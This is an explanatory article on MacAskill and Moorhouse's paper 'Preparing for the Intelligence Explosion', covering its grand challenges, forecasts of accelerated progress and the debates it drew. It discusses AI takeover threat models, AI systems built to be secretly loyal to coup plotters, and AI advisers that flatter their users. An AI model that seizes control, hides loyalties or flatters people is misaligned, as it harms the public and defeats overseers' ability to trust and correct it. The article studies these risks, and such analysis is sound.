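# MacAskill and Moorhouse's "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" and its grand challenges

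## What is the paper, and why does it say that solving alignment is not enough?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is a paper by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. Their research nonprofit, Forethought, published it on 11 March 2025, and they posted it to a preprint server that June. MacAskill is a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of doing good. Many of its members work on risks from AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) announced the paper on the movement's online forum, where they wrote that it sets the high-level agenda for the work Forethought is likely to do.

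An intelligence explosion is a very rapid and sustained rise in the collective capabilities of AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human in essentially every cognitive domain. They also expect AI research labour to speed up technology in general, producing roughly a century of progress in a decade. Much of the earlier writing on intelligence explosions concerned alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. If alignment fails, it could lead to AI takeover, in which misaligned systems permanently take control from humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that danger, but they argue that a world with aligned AI would still face other decisions that are hard to reverse, and that people need to prepare for some of them before superintelligence exists.

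They call these decisions grand challenges and sort them under ten headings: AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, power-concentrating mechanisms, value lock-in mechanisms, AI agents and digital minds, space governance, new competitive pressures, epistemic disruption (damage to how people reason and form beliefs), abundance, and unknown unknowns. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, MacAskill described two ways of finding them. One is to imagine the changes a decade of very fast progress would bring and see what problems arise. The other is to picture a good future after human-level AI and work backwards to how we might fail to reach it. He also said he had come to take seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years.

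### The definition of a grand challenge

In the main text a grand challenge is a fork in the road of human progress. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse define it exactly: the choices people make about the development must raise or lower the expected value of all life that began on Earth by a thousandth or more. The thousandth is a fraction of the gap in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly morally motivated and works together for the best outcome. In symbols:

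|EV(handled one way) − EV(handled another way)| ≥ 0.001 × (V_ideal − V_extinction)

EV is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The probabilities are those an idealised observer would assign on the evidence available at the time of the challenge. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, the ideal civilisation has a value of 1,000, and the future is worth 500 on average if humanity survives. A decision that adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of extinction then lowers EV by one point, which is just enough to meet the threshold.

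MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the idea of a grand challenge with existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Their concept is broader in three ways. First, it includes partial losses. A technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources could be a grand challenge, though most of humanity's potential would remain. Second, it depends on how likely good outcomes are, whereas Ord's definition depends on whether they are possible. Under a stable global dictatorship, a successful revolution might stay possible but very unlikely, so humanity would keep its potential but lose most of its expected value. Third, it does not presuppose that the far future matters, because someone who values only the next few decades can apply the same test to those decades.

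The threshold for a grand challenge is low, and passing it doesn't show how important a challenge is. A development that can shift expected value by a thousandth and one that can shift it by a third both qualify, though the second matters more than three hundred times as much. A list of ten headings therefore can't settle how much effort should go to takeover and how much to everything else, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also need an argument about timing.

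### Which problems can wait for superintelligence?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against what they call the "all or nothing" view, which is common among people who expect superintelligence. In its strongest form, the view is that today's work on problems other than alignment achieves almost nothing, whether or not superintelligence turns out to be aligned. If it is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and no space treaty or law on digital minds will matter. If it is aligned, it will be better than any human at drafting treaties, designing institutions and defending against pandemics, so humanity can hand over whatever problems remain instead of relying on slower work done today. On this view, only alignment work affects which outcome occurs.

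MacAskill and Moorhouse think some problems can be left for advanced AI to solve. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching by hand for more drug candidates helps only until the AI arrives, because the AI will then find far more than the earlier search did. They also expect nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences to come late in the intelligence explosion, and see limited value in preparing for either now. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in these technologies, because they could affect other challenges.

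The dilemma fails when a problem arrives before AI can help with it. AI may become good enough to distort public reasoning before anyone can use it to govern the distortion. People who want power could also use AI of intermediate ability to entrench themselves in a country or an AI company. A later superintelligence would not restore the balance, because those people would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, since a takeover is easier when the AIs are helping willing humans who already hold some power. Alignment does not remove the danger and can increase it, because a system that does exactly what its user intends will also obey a user who intends a coup. The danger is greater if years pass between very capable AI and superintelligence than if only a few weeks do, because such people have more time to act.

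The chance to deal with some later problems also comes early. Governments are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, which could affect how far countries later build up drone armies. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Some work is also slow, and superintelligence might not speed it up. Treaties take years to negotiate, and people who will make large decisions need time to learn the background. Politicians and chief executives hold their posts for years, so any effort to have responsible people in charge when superintelligence arrives has to start before then.

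A further opportunity exists only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first, because a winner that already held everything would only lose by sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing, without knowing which of them will win (what philosophers call a veil of ignorance), that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They suggest that each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Both options average 20% of the total, so the preference depends on diminishing returns, meaning that the first fifth of the world's resources has to be worth more to a country than the last fifth. If value grows with the square root of the share, for instance, the sure 20% is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. A rival with the other 80% chance gains too, since a sure 80% is worth 0.89 and the gamble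 0.80.

That last step is also the weak point, because the winner has the same reason to break the deal as it would have had to refuse it. On the square-root scale, and assuming each country would keep its own word, the weaker country gains from signing only if it thinks its rival is at least 31% likely to honour the deal. For the stronger country, the threshold is 47%. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very hard, and suggest that AI itself could help. Their domestic example needs less trust. Almost every American might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize the government, and they could now support restrictions that the likely winners would later resist.

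In their remaining reply, MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that superintelligence will be able to help, but ask when, how and whom it will help. Preparing good data, well-posed questions and suitable software in advance could make useful AI advice available a few months sooner, which could matter a lot when change is very fast. Officials may be unable to use the best systems because of procurement rules or privacy concerns, or may not trust them. Many already choose advisers for loyalty over expertise. An AI adviser might flatter a politician and help with narrow self-interest, or it might question the politician's assumptions and refuse. Developers set such traits in documents that specify how a model should behave, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think standards written now could carry over to superintelligent advisers. Access to these advisers could be limited to the leaders of AI companies or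 spread across society. Even if an aligned superintelligence could work out how to solve a problem, the problem might remain unsolved because nobody in power asked for its advice or followed it.

### If takeover is the default outcome

A week after publication, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, objected under the forum announcement that the paper rests on the unproven assumption that superintelligence can be aligned or controlled at all. He cited the paper's acknowledgment that there are reasonable arguments for expecting misalignment and takeover by default. On this view, preventing takeover takes priority over the other nine challenges, most of which arise only if humans stay in charge.

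Moorhouse agreed that someone who thinks takeover overwhelmingly likely should focus on preventing it. But he replied that "default" means what happens without countermeasures, and that where effort should go depends not only on whether a failure would ruin everything, but also on how likely it is and how much a given effort would achieve. A car crash on the way to a wedding would undo all the preparations, yet couples don't spend their whole budget on car safety. Colbourn answered that the comparison fails because crashes are rare. He thought a better one would be a wedding where one partner is due to leave beforehand on a mission to Mars that half the engineers among the guests expect to be fatal.

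Moorhouse also compared two people who agree about how tractable and neglected each kind of work is, but put the probability of takeover at 60% and 1%. The first person thinks takeover work is 60 times as important as the second person does. Other work matters only in futures without takeover, to which they give 40% and 99%, so the first person thinks it is 40/99, or about 0.4, times as important as the second does. Colbourn, who put the risk at about 90%, redid the calculation with that figure.

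| Probability of takeover | Importance of takeover work, against the 1% view | Importance of other work, against the 1% view | Takeover work ÷ other work, for the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 60% | 60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.10 | 9 |

The last column is based on the assumption that a unit of effort can either remove some fraction of the takeover risk or add the same fraction to the value of a future without takeover. Someone who puts the risk at 60% would then favour work on preventing takeover by only three to two, and someone who puts it at 90% by nine to one.

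The factors of 60 and 90 assume that a unit of effort removes a fixed share of the risk, and so removes more when the risk is high. If it instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, people with different risk estimates value takeover work equally and differ only in how they value other work. Colbourn rejected equal tractability, arguing that if the only way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence, work on living with it is redundant except in a few futures where humanity gets lucky. Moorhouse replied that this made sense, given the premise. Elsewhere in the thread he conceded that the paper should perhaps have emphasised pausing more.

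The premise depends partly on how reliable alignment has to be. Colbourn asked for "13 9s", a failure rate of one in ten trillion, and said that current techniques do not reach three. Even at that rate, a trillion actions would carry about a 10% chance of at least one failure. Another commenter, Sharmake, thought one or two nines might be enough, because an AI would get perhaps hundreds or thousands of real chances to take over, and because developers who caught one attempt could use what they learned to prevent the next. Two nines, a 1% failure rate, would still mean about ten failures in a thousand chances, so Sharmake's case depends on developers catching an attempt before one succeeds, which Colbourn doubted. Moorhouse said he had no informed view on whether engineers would ever be able to estimate failure rates for AI as they do for bridges and aircraft, and called that a reason to be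 worried.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The argument resumed in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, and they call for an international halt to its development. MIRI had already taken a similar position in *The Problem* (2024), which reports that the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade.

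MacAskill reviewed the book on X and was disappointed. He thought it skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use large amounts of AI labour to align the next generation of systems. He also thought the proposed ban was very unlikely to happen and distracted from more practical measures. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote a long reply, in which he read MacAskill as asking governments to sit back. Bensinger argued that MacAskill's optimism depended on several contested premises all being true, and that even 90% confidence in all of them would leave a one-in-ten chance of ruin. He also argued that gradual progress would not help much. He compared it to a general who receives one new soldier a day. At some point the general will be able to stage a coup, and tests from before that day reveal little about what the general will do after it.

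MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misread him. He described the risk of takeover as high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%, and has elsewhere estimated it at 1% to 10%. He favoured pursuing many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow the intelligence explosion. He added that the book did not argue for a one-in-ten chance of ruin. Bensinger later admitted he had been overconfident about MacAskill's views, but still thought the review had played down his worries.

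Bensinger and MacAskill continued to disagree about whether anything short of a halt would be enough. Bensinger expects hurried researchers, even with AI help, to produce shallow fixes that fail under pressure. MacAskill sees no grounds for being so sure of that. On the assumptions behind the table's last column, the other challenges deserve between 60% and 99% of the effort for any takeover risk within MacAskill's range. The paper's case for working on many challenges can therefore hold even if takeover risk is fairly high, but not if, as Colbourn argues, the risk is 90% and there is only one remedy.

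A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found the book's central thesis unproven. It left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system. Much of MacAskill and Moorhouse's case concerns the last question.

### Other responses

The sympathetic blog post *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane* called the paper "thoughtful, cogent, and persuasive" and its core thesis probably right, though its author had an interest in praising the paper because he or she hoped to be hired by Forethought. MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) asked the whole movement to expand beyond traditional AI safety into neglected areas such as AI welfare, AI character and AI persuasion. He made the case again in a Forethought podcast episode, *How Philanthropy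 Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), where he and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed challenges beyond takeover and whether donors should pay for AI labour during an intelligence explosion.

Writers outside effective altruism have criticized the outlook behind such work. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) attacked the story that superintelligence is inevitable and that only the people building it can keep humanity safe. Colbourn had already made a similar complaint about "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion". Moorhouse replied that the paper's argument is conditional, and that he and MacAskill think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century but agree that people can change the odds. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) accused the movement of growing too close to AI companies and too open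 to handing the future to AI, and called on humanists to take the lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse share at least part of that concern. They warn that if only a small group, such as the leaders of AI companies, has superintelligent advice, the rest of society may be unable to hold that group to account.

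## Would AI researchers produce a century of progress in a decade?

MacAskill and Moorhouse introduce their forecast by asking readers to imagine all the scientific, technological and political developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and three months later an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

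If every process sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But people can't think, learn or negotiate ten times faster, and many institutions keep fixed schedules. In a second version of the thought experiment, the technology takes the full century to arrive, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would then have about a tenth of the usual time to understand and respond to each grand challenge.

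The decade in the forecast starts soon after human parity, not in 2025. Human parity is the point at which AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, and technology might not speed up until a few years after that. In the original paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse called parity with the best human researchers "fairly likely" within the coming years. They changed the timeframe to the coming decade or two in the web version. They were bolder in a short summary for Forethought's newsletter, writing that the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out".

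### How fast is AI research effort growing?

AI research effort is the research-relevant thinking done by all AI systems, measured in equivalent human researchers. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing 4.5x a year. Better algorithms were also cutting the computation needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. Together these multiply "effective" training compute by 13.5 a year, which they round down to 10. They then assume that developers use the whole gain to run equally capable models with less computing power, so the same hardware supports ten times as many AI researchers. The hardware available for running models was also growing about 2.5x a year. Multiplying 10 by 2.5, they estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25x a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers.

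"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort. This figure comes from dividing AI research effort's annual growth of 2,400%, a 25-fold increase, by human research effort's 4%. Because both quantities compound, the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates, about 82, is a better comparison. Human research effort would need about 82 years to grow 25-fold, which AI research effort does in one.

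The estimate leaves out some likely gains. Developers could use extra computing power to make models smarter as well as more numerous, and techniques applied after training, such as teaching models to use tools, might add another 3x a year. But the step from cheaper training to cheaper running is shaky. The main text assumes that both get cheaper at roughly the same rate, citing a 500-fold fall in the price of matching GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, in under three years. According to a footnote, however, a language model needs four times the effective training compute to become twice as cheap to run. At that rate, AI research effort would grow about 8x a year instead of 25x.

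MacAskill and Moorhouse give two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing, and other improvements come more slowly than they do today. In the aggressive one, parity comes early and AI greatly speeds up its own improvement.

| Growth per year | Trend in March 2025 | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5x | none | 2x |
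| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 2.5x | 5x |
| Inference compute | 2.5x | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | at least 25x | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort over the whole decade | – | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

A later passage gives the conservative total as ten billion-fold, a thousand times higher. The web version still contained both figures in August 2026. The calculations below use ten million because only that figure follows from the inputs. The web version also adds a caveat that scaling up models might soon bring much smaller improvements.

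### The software feedback loop

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill describe a software feedback loop. AI improves algorithms, training data and other software techniques. This produces better AI, which improves them further. The loop needs no additional chips, so it could continue after hardware growth stops.

Such a loop can easily stall. The Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, presumably made Xerox's engineers a little more productive, but photocopiers did not improve explosively. Rapid progress sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, over many doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI meets this condition. They also see a lot of room for improvement, since language models seem to use very roughly 100,000 times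 as much computation in learning as a human does by adulthood.

Later economic work reached similar odds by a different method. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separated the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform (capability) from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power (efficiency). Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If AI becomes much more efficient but cannot do some necessary tasks, those tasks limit progress. If it can do nearly every task but becomes no more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more work. Tadepalli estimated how many times each doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, where a value above one is enough. The central estimates were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both exceeded one in 49% of simulations. The model omits possible shortages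 of computing power for experiments and training, so the true odds may be lower.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress was already sustaining itself by speeding up AI research. They measured capability with an index from Epoch AI, a research group, and calculated that for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimated that each point had raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents, though this figure appeared to be rising.

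The century-in-a-decade claim does not depend on this loop. The conservative scenario excludes it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in their announcement that the result holds even if computing power stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly. The claim does require a way to turn research effort into technology.

### From research effort to technology

For this step, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

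growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, measured by productivity, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. S is total research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent λ reflects "stepping on toes", the tendency of people working at the same time to duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as much effort speeds up progress only about 32-fold. The exponent β reflects "fishing out", the tendency of researchers to find the easiest ideas first. With β at 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth from a given effort to about a fifth.

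If research effort grows 4% a year, productivity growth in the equation settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. At that rate, productivity rises about 3.5-fold over a century, so a century of progress in a decade means a 3.5-fold rise in ten years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort. They assume that effort jumps 21.5-fold overnight, which makes progress ten times faster, and then grows 40% a year to offset ideas becoming harder to find. AI research effort is unlikely to jump so suddenly. If it rises smoothly from today's level, their equation requires growth of 2.2x a year, or about 2,700-fold over the decade. The conservative scenario's growth of 5x a year easily exceeds both requirements. They calculate that this would raise productivity about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of progress.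 Solving the equation for a smooth rise gives about 280 years.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

So far the calculation treats research as pure thinking, but researchers also need laboratories, equipment and time. A drug trial takes months or years however clever its designers are. In another footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into cognitive work, C, and physical inputs, P:

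S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists commonly use to combine two inputs, and 0.7 is labour's approximate share of research spending. If physical inputs don't grow, cognitive effort has to rise roughly 10,000-fold instead of 600-fold. The table shows how the conservative scenario changes with this adjustment and with the less favourable exchange rate between training and running costs, assuming effort rises smoothly.

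| Version of the conservative scenario | Rise in total research effort | Years of progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 10 million-fold | about 280 |
| Less favourable exchange rate | 100,000-fold | about 175 |
| No growth in physical inputs | 80,000-fold | about 170 |
| Both changes | 3,000-fold | about 100 |

The claim holds comfortably under either change alone, but only barely under both. The Cobb-Douglas function also favors the claim, because it assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function. When the elasticity is below 1, the scarcer input limits output, however much of the other is added. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same 70% weight on thinking, even unlimited thinking would raise research effort only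 3.3-fold and make progress at most about 2.5 times faster.

Another footnote, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell, considers research that depends on experiments done one after another. In this model, growth rises with the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points. In the conservative scenario, productivity growth rises from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They concede that this is close enough to the tenfold threshold that the case "no longer seems clear", especially once fishing out is added back. But growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. It averages about 10.6% over the ten years, which amounts to roughly 70 years of progress. The aggressive scenario would still produce about 130 years of progress.

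The philosopher David Thorstad had already raised the problem of bottlenecks against older theories of an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he pointed out that if a tenth of an algorithm's component processes cannot be sped up, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. A century of progress in a decade requires a tenfold gain. If the same arithmetic applies to research as a whole, the forecast fails when more than a tenth of the work has to proceed at its old speed.

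MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so large advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow progress in medicine or particle physics. But they add that a field's share of the economy can shrink as it becomes more productive, as farming's did, so fast progress in a few fields may raise overall productivity less than expected. They also expect AI to get more out of each experiment. If laboratory time is scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data and replace some physical tests with simulations.

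The evidence from AI research on how far such methods can go is split. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four leading AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, so thinking could easily replace it. The estimate fell to about zero when they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

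Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that experiments accounted for 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. Neither elasticity estimate is reliable enough to settle the question, and substitution may be harder in fields that depend on clinical trials or large machines.

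Physical inputs could also grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to lead to an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots replace human labour and factories build more factories. People would have to build the first capable robots, so growth would start gradually. After that, if a set of automated factories takes two years to copy itself and three-quarters of capacity goes into copying, industry would double about every two and a half years. A robot costing $100,000 and working around the clock might do $250,000 worth of labour a year, paying for itself in under six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention fruit flies, which can double their mass in less than a week, as a hint that growth could eventually be far faster. Energy would not limit growth for a long time, because capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would supply about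 100 times what humanity uses now. This expansion would ease a shortage of laboratories and chips but do little to shorten a trial that has to follow patients for years.

### Fodor's objections and the evidence since

In a 2025 critique of the forecast, the cognitive science researcher James Fodor called its comparison of growth rates unfair because it counts yearly improvements in AI researchers' hardware and software but not improvements in human researchers' tools. That is a reasonable complaint about the 600-fold figure, but it hardly affects the forecast, since AI effort growing 5x a year would soon dwarf any plausible improvement in human productivity.

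Fodor's doubts about extrapolation matter more. The trends depend on one another, because companies will invest less in computing power if algorithms stop improving. Many technologies also improve quickly and then slow down, as genome sequencing did. Fodor noted that the evidence for a software feedback loop came from four narrow areas of software, and that the researchers who studied them had warned of serious problems with their own methods. He also thought that MacAskill and Moorhouse relied too heavily on benchmarks, which models can pass by using shortcuts or because the answers were in their training data. A survey of Danish workers had found that chatbots changed earnings and hours by less than 1%, and he knew of no case in which language models had significantly sped up any part of science.

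Moorhouse accepted much of this. He agreed that benchmark scores often don't carry over to real work, and that speeding up tasks that take 20% of a researcher's time saves at most that 20%. He put the chance of a software-only intelligence explosion at perhaps 40%, and thought tenfold technological progress across the board was unlikely by 2030. But he saw some reason to expect the scaling trends to continue, because they had held over many orders of magnitude. He called much faster growth after parity plausible, "though not overwhelmingly likely". This is more cautious than the paper's judgment that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

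Some evidence counts against Fodor's remark about science, though it comes from AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, which found algorithms that cut the time needed to train such models by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents have also recently advanced the state of the art on some optimisation problems. But they warn that AI progress could accelerate on easily verified tasks, including coding and much of mathematics, without a similar acceleration in the abilities that matter to the wider economy.

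Automation has moved quickly inside AI companies. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take employees days.

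These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that research could speed up substantially before full automation. METR also thought the report's survey on model use provided little evidence about risk, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

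The same caution applies to other self-reported figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated productivity gains from AI of 1.4 to 2 times, and an Anthropic document that reports a gain of roughly four times from one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview. They say the size of such gains is hard to interpret, but the upward trend is clear.

Benchmarks of AI research give mixed results. In company documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. Benchmark questions also differ from the real problems of training a language model. Cunningham and colleagues cite other research that found AI weak at both judging and carrying out research ideas. If AI does most of the coding but people still have to supply the new ideas, producing those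 ideas becomes the slow step in Thorstad's arithmetic.

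## How could faster progress bring new weapons, concentrated power and worse public reasoning?

Faster progress would bring weapons as well as medicines. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about new means of destruction, technologies that would let a few people take and keep power, and damage to public reasoning that would make every other challenge harder to handle. These dangers are connected, because a group can gain power from a weapon without using it, and some safeguards against one danger make another worse.

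### Destructive technologies

The Black Death killed a third to a half of Europe's people. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an engineered pathogen could spread faster and kill nearly everyone it infected. They also think a technology explosion would reduce the money and expertise needed to make one. Unless governments prepared on a large scale, such as by stockpiling protective suits, a single release could kill most people on Earth.

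Engineers can already build winged drones the size of a bumblebee. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that one deadly autonomous drone for every person alive would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, so a country could build such a force quickly and in secret. Their footnote miscalculates the volume of a 4 × 4 × 2 cm drone as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. At the correct volume, the ten billion drones in their calculation would need 320,000 cubic metres, more than the hangar's 260,000. One for each of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive would need about 262,000 cubic metres, which would just about fill the hangar, so the claim survives. But storage space is a poor guide to how hard it would be to manufacture, power and launch the swarm. Cost matters more, and at present it is much cheaper to build and fly a swarm than to defend against one.

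Nuclear arsenals could also grow. Between 1925 and the 1980s, the explosive power of the world's weapons rose ten-thousandfold, and an industrial explosion could make a similar increase affordable. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full-scale war with today's arsenals, but much more likely if arsenals were orders of magnitude larger. But industrial capacity has not been the main limit on arsenals for decades. The nuclear powers cut their stockpiles after the 1980s while the world economy kept growing, so this danger depends on a political decision to expand them again.

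The most speculative technology is atomically precise manufacturing, which means building objects by guiding reactive molecules into place. It could produce computer chips and targeted medicines, but also new weapons, including "mirror" bacteria that immune systems could hardly fight. Living cells assemble proteins in roughly this way, which shows that some version is possible but not that engineers could soon build a general-purpose one.

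Fast progress could also make countries more willing to use the weapons they have. Nuclear deterrence works because each side can retaliate. A state with effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation, and a rival that saw this coming might attack while its missiles could still get through. This is a security dilemma, in which steps that protect one country make others less safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite "Thucydides' Trap", the idea that a leading power may go to war to stop a rising power from overtaking it. The weaker side can also have a motive to attack early. If the United States were pulling clearly ahead, China might use force before the American lead became overwhelming.

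Waste heat also limits peaceful growth. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, or about 5,000 times as much as humanity uses now, their waste heat alone would warm the planet by tens of degrees.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a technology explosion would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. The total risk might not rise, because the dangerous period might also be shorter. A risk of 0.1% a year for a century and a risk of 1% a year for a decade both add up to a little under 10%. The total rises if protection falls behind, so they want defences built early. Against pathogens, they suggest stockpiles of advanced protective equipment, systems for tracking new diseases, and indoor lamps that emit far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs and appears to be safe for people. Defenders have to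 manufacture and install all this in huge quantities, while an attacker may need only one successful pathogen.

Wealth could help, because richer societies tend to spend a larger share of their income on safety. But societies would have to become richer before the worst weapons are developed. In the meantime, a reckless group could use a pathogen for blackmail. It would have an advantage over groups that value many lives, including those of their own members, because such groups cannot credibly threaten to end those lives.

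### Concentrated power

Even a dictator needs soldiers to put down uprisings and officials to run the state, and these people can desert or overthrow their leader. If AI systems took over these jobs and obeyed only the ruler, that check would gradually disappear. People who repaired military drones or ran power stations would keep some leverage until machines could replace them too. But to put down an uprising, a ruler might need to automate only the units that would otherwise have to fire on the crowd.

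Automated armies could also make coups easier. Plotters might gain control of them through political manoeuvring, a cyber-attack, a hidden backdoor or instructions planted by an insider. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a cyber-attack is especially attractive to a foreign enemy, because the enemy can take control of a country's forces instead of just disabling them. The plotters could also be employees of the company that built the system, or leaders already in office. A company at the technological frontier might even build an army from scratch.

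A month after the paper came out, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, developed this argument. AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence could replace the people whose support a coup now requires. The heads of an AI project could build systems, including military robots, that are secretly loyal to them. A few senior officials could also keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to gain influence until they were strong enough to seize control. According to Forethought, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and established democracies are also at risk.

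Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several outside parties. They also recommend that governments supervise frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. Some of these measures would also help prevent AI takeover. Someone who attempts a coup with AI in place of human supporters has nobody left to keep the AI in check, so the attempt could end with misaligned systems in charge. An audit that can find a secret loyalty to a chief executive might also find goals that no human intended. To that extent, preventing takeover competes less with work on other challenges than it seemed to in Moorhouse's argument with Colbourn.

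Power could also become concentrated without a coup. If AI does most of the work, income will go mainly to the owners of capital and land, and ownership is already much more unequal than income. Differences in growth between countries would also matter more. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if the US economy had grown by 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020, instead of about 3%, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. However, the arithmetic gives a little over a third of its actual size, or nearly twice the size of Germany's.

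Even countries on the same path can drift apart if growth itself keeps accelerating. In a toy example from another footnote, an economy's output at time t is e^(t²), where e is about 2.718. A rival has a lead of one period, so its output is e^((t+1)²). Dividing the second by the first gives:

leader's output ÷ follower's output = e^(2t+1)

| Time t | Follower's output | Leader's output | Leader ÷ follower |
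|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 20 |
| 2 | 55 | 8,103 | 148 |

Here the leader is about 20 times larger than the follower at t = 1 and about 150 times larger at t = 2, although the follower is never more than one period behind. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the leader would stay about 2.7 times larger.

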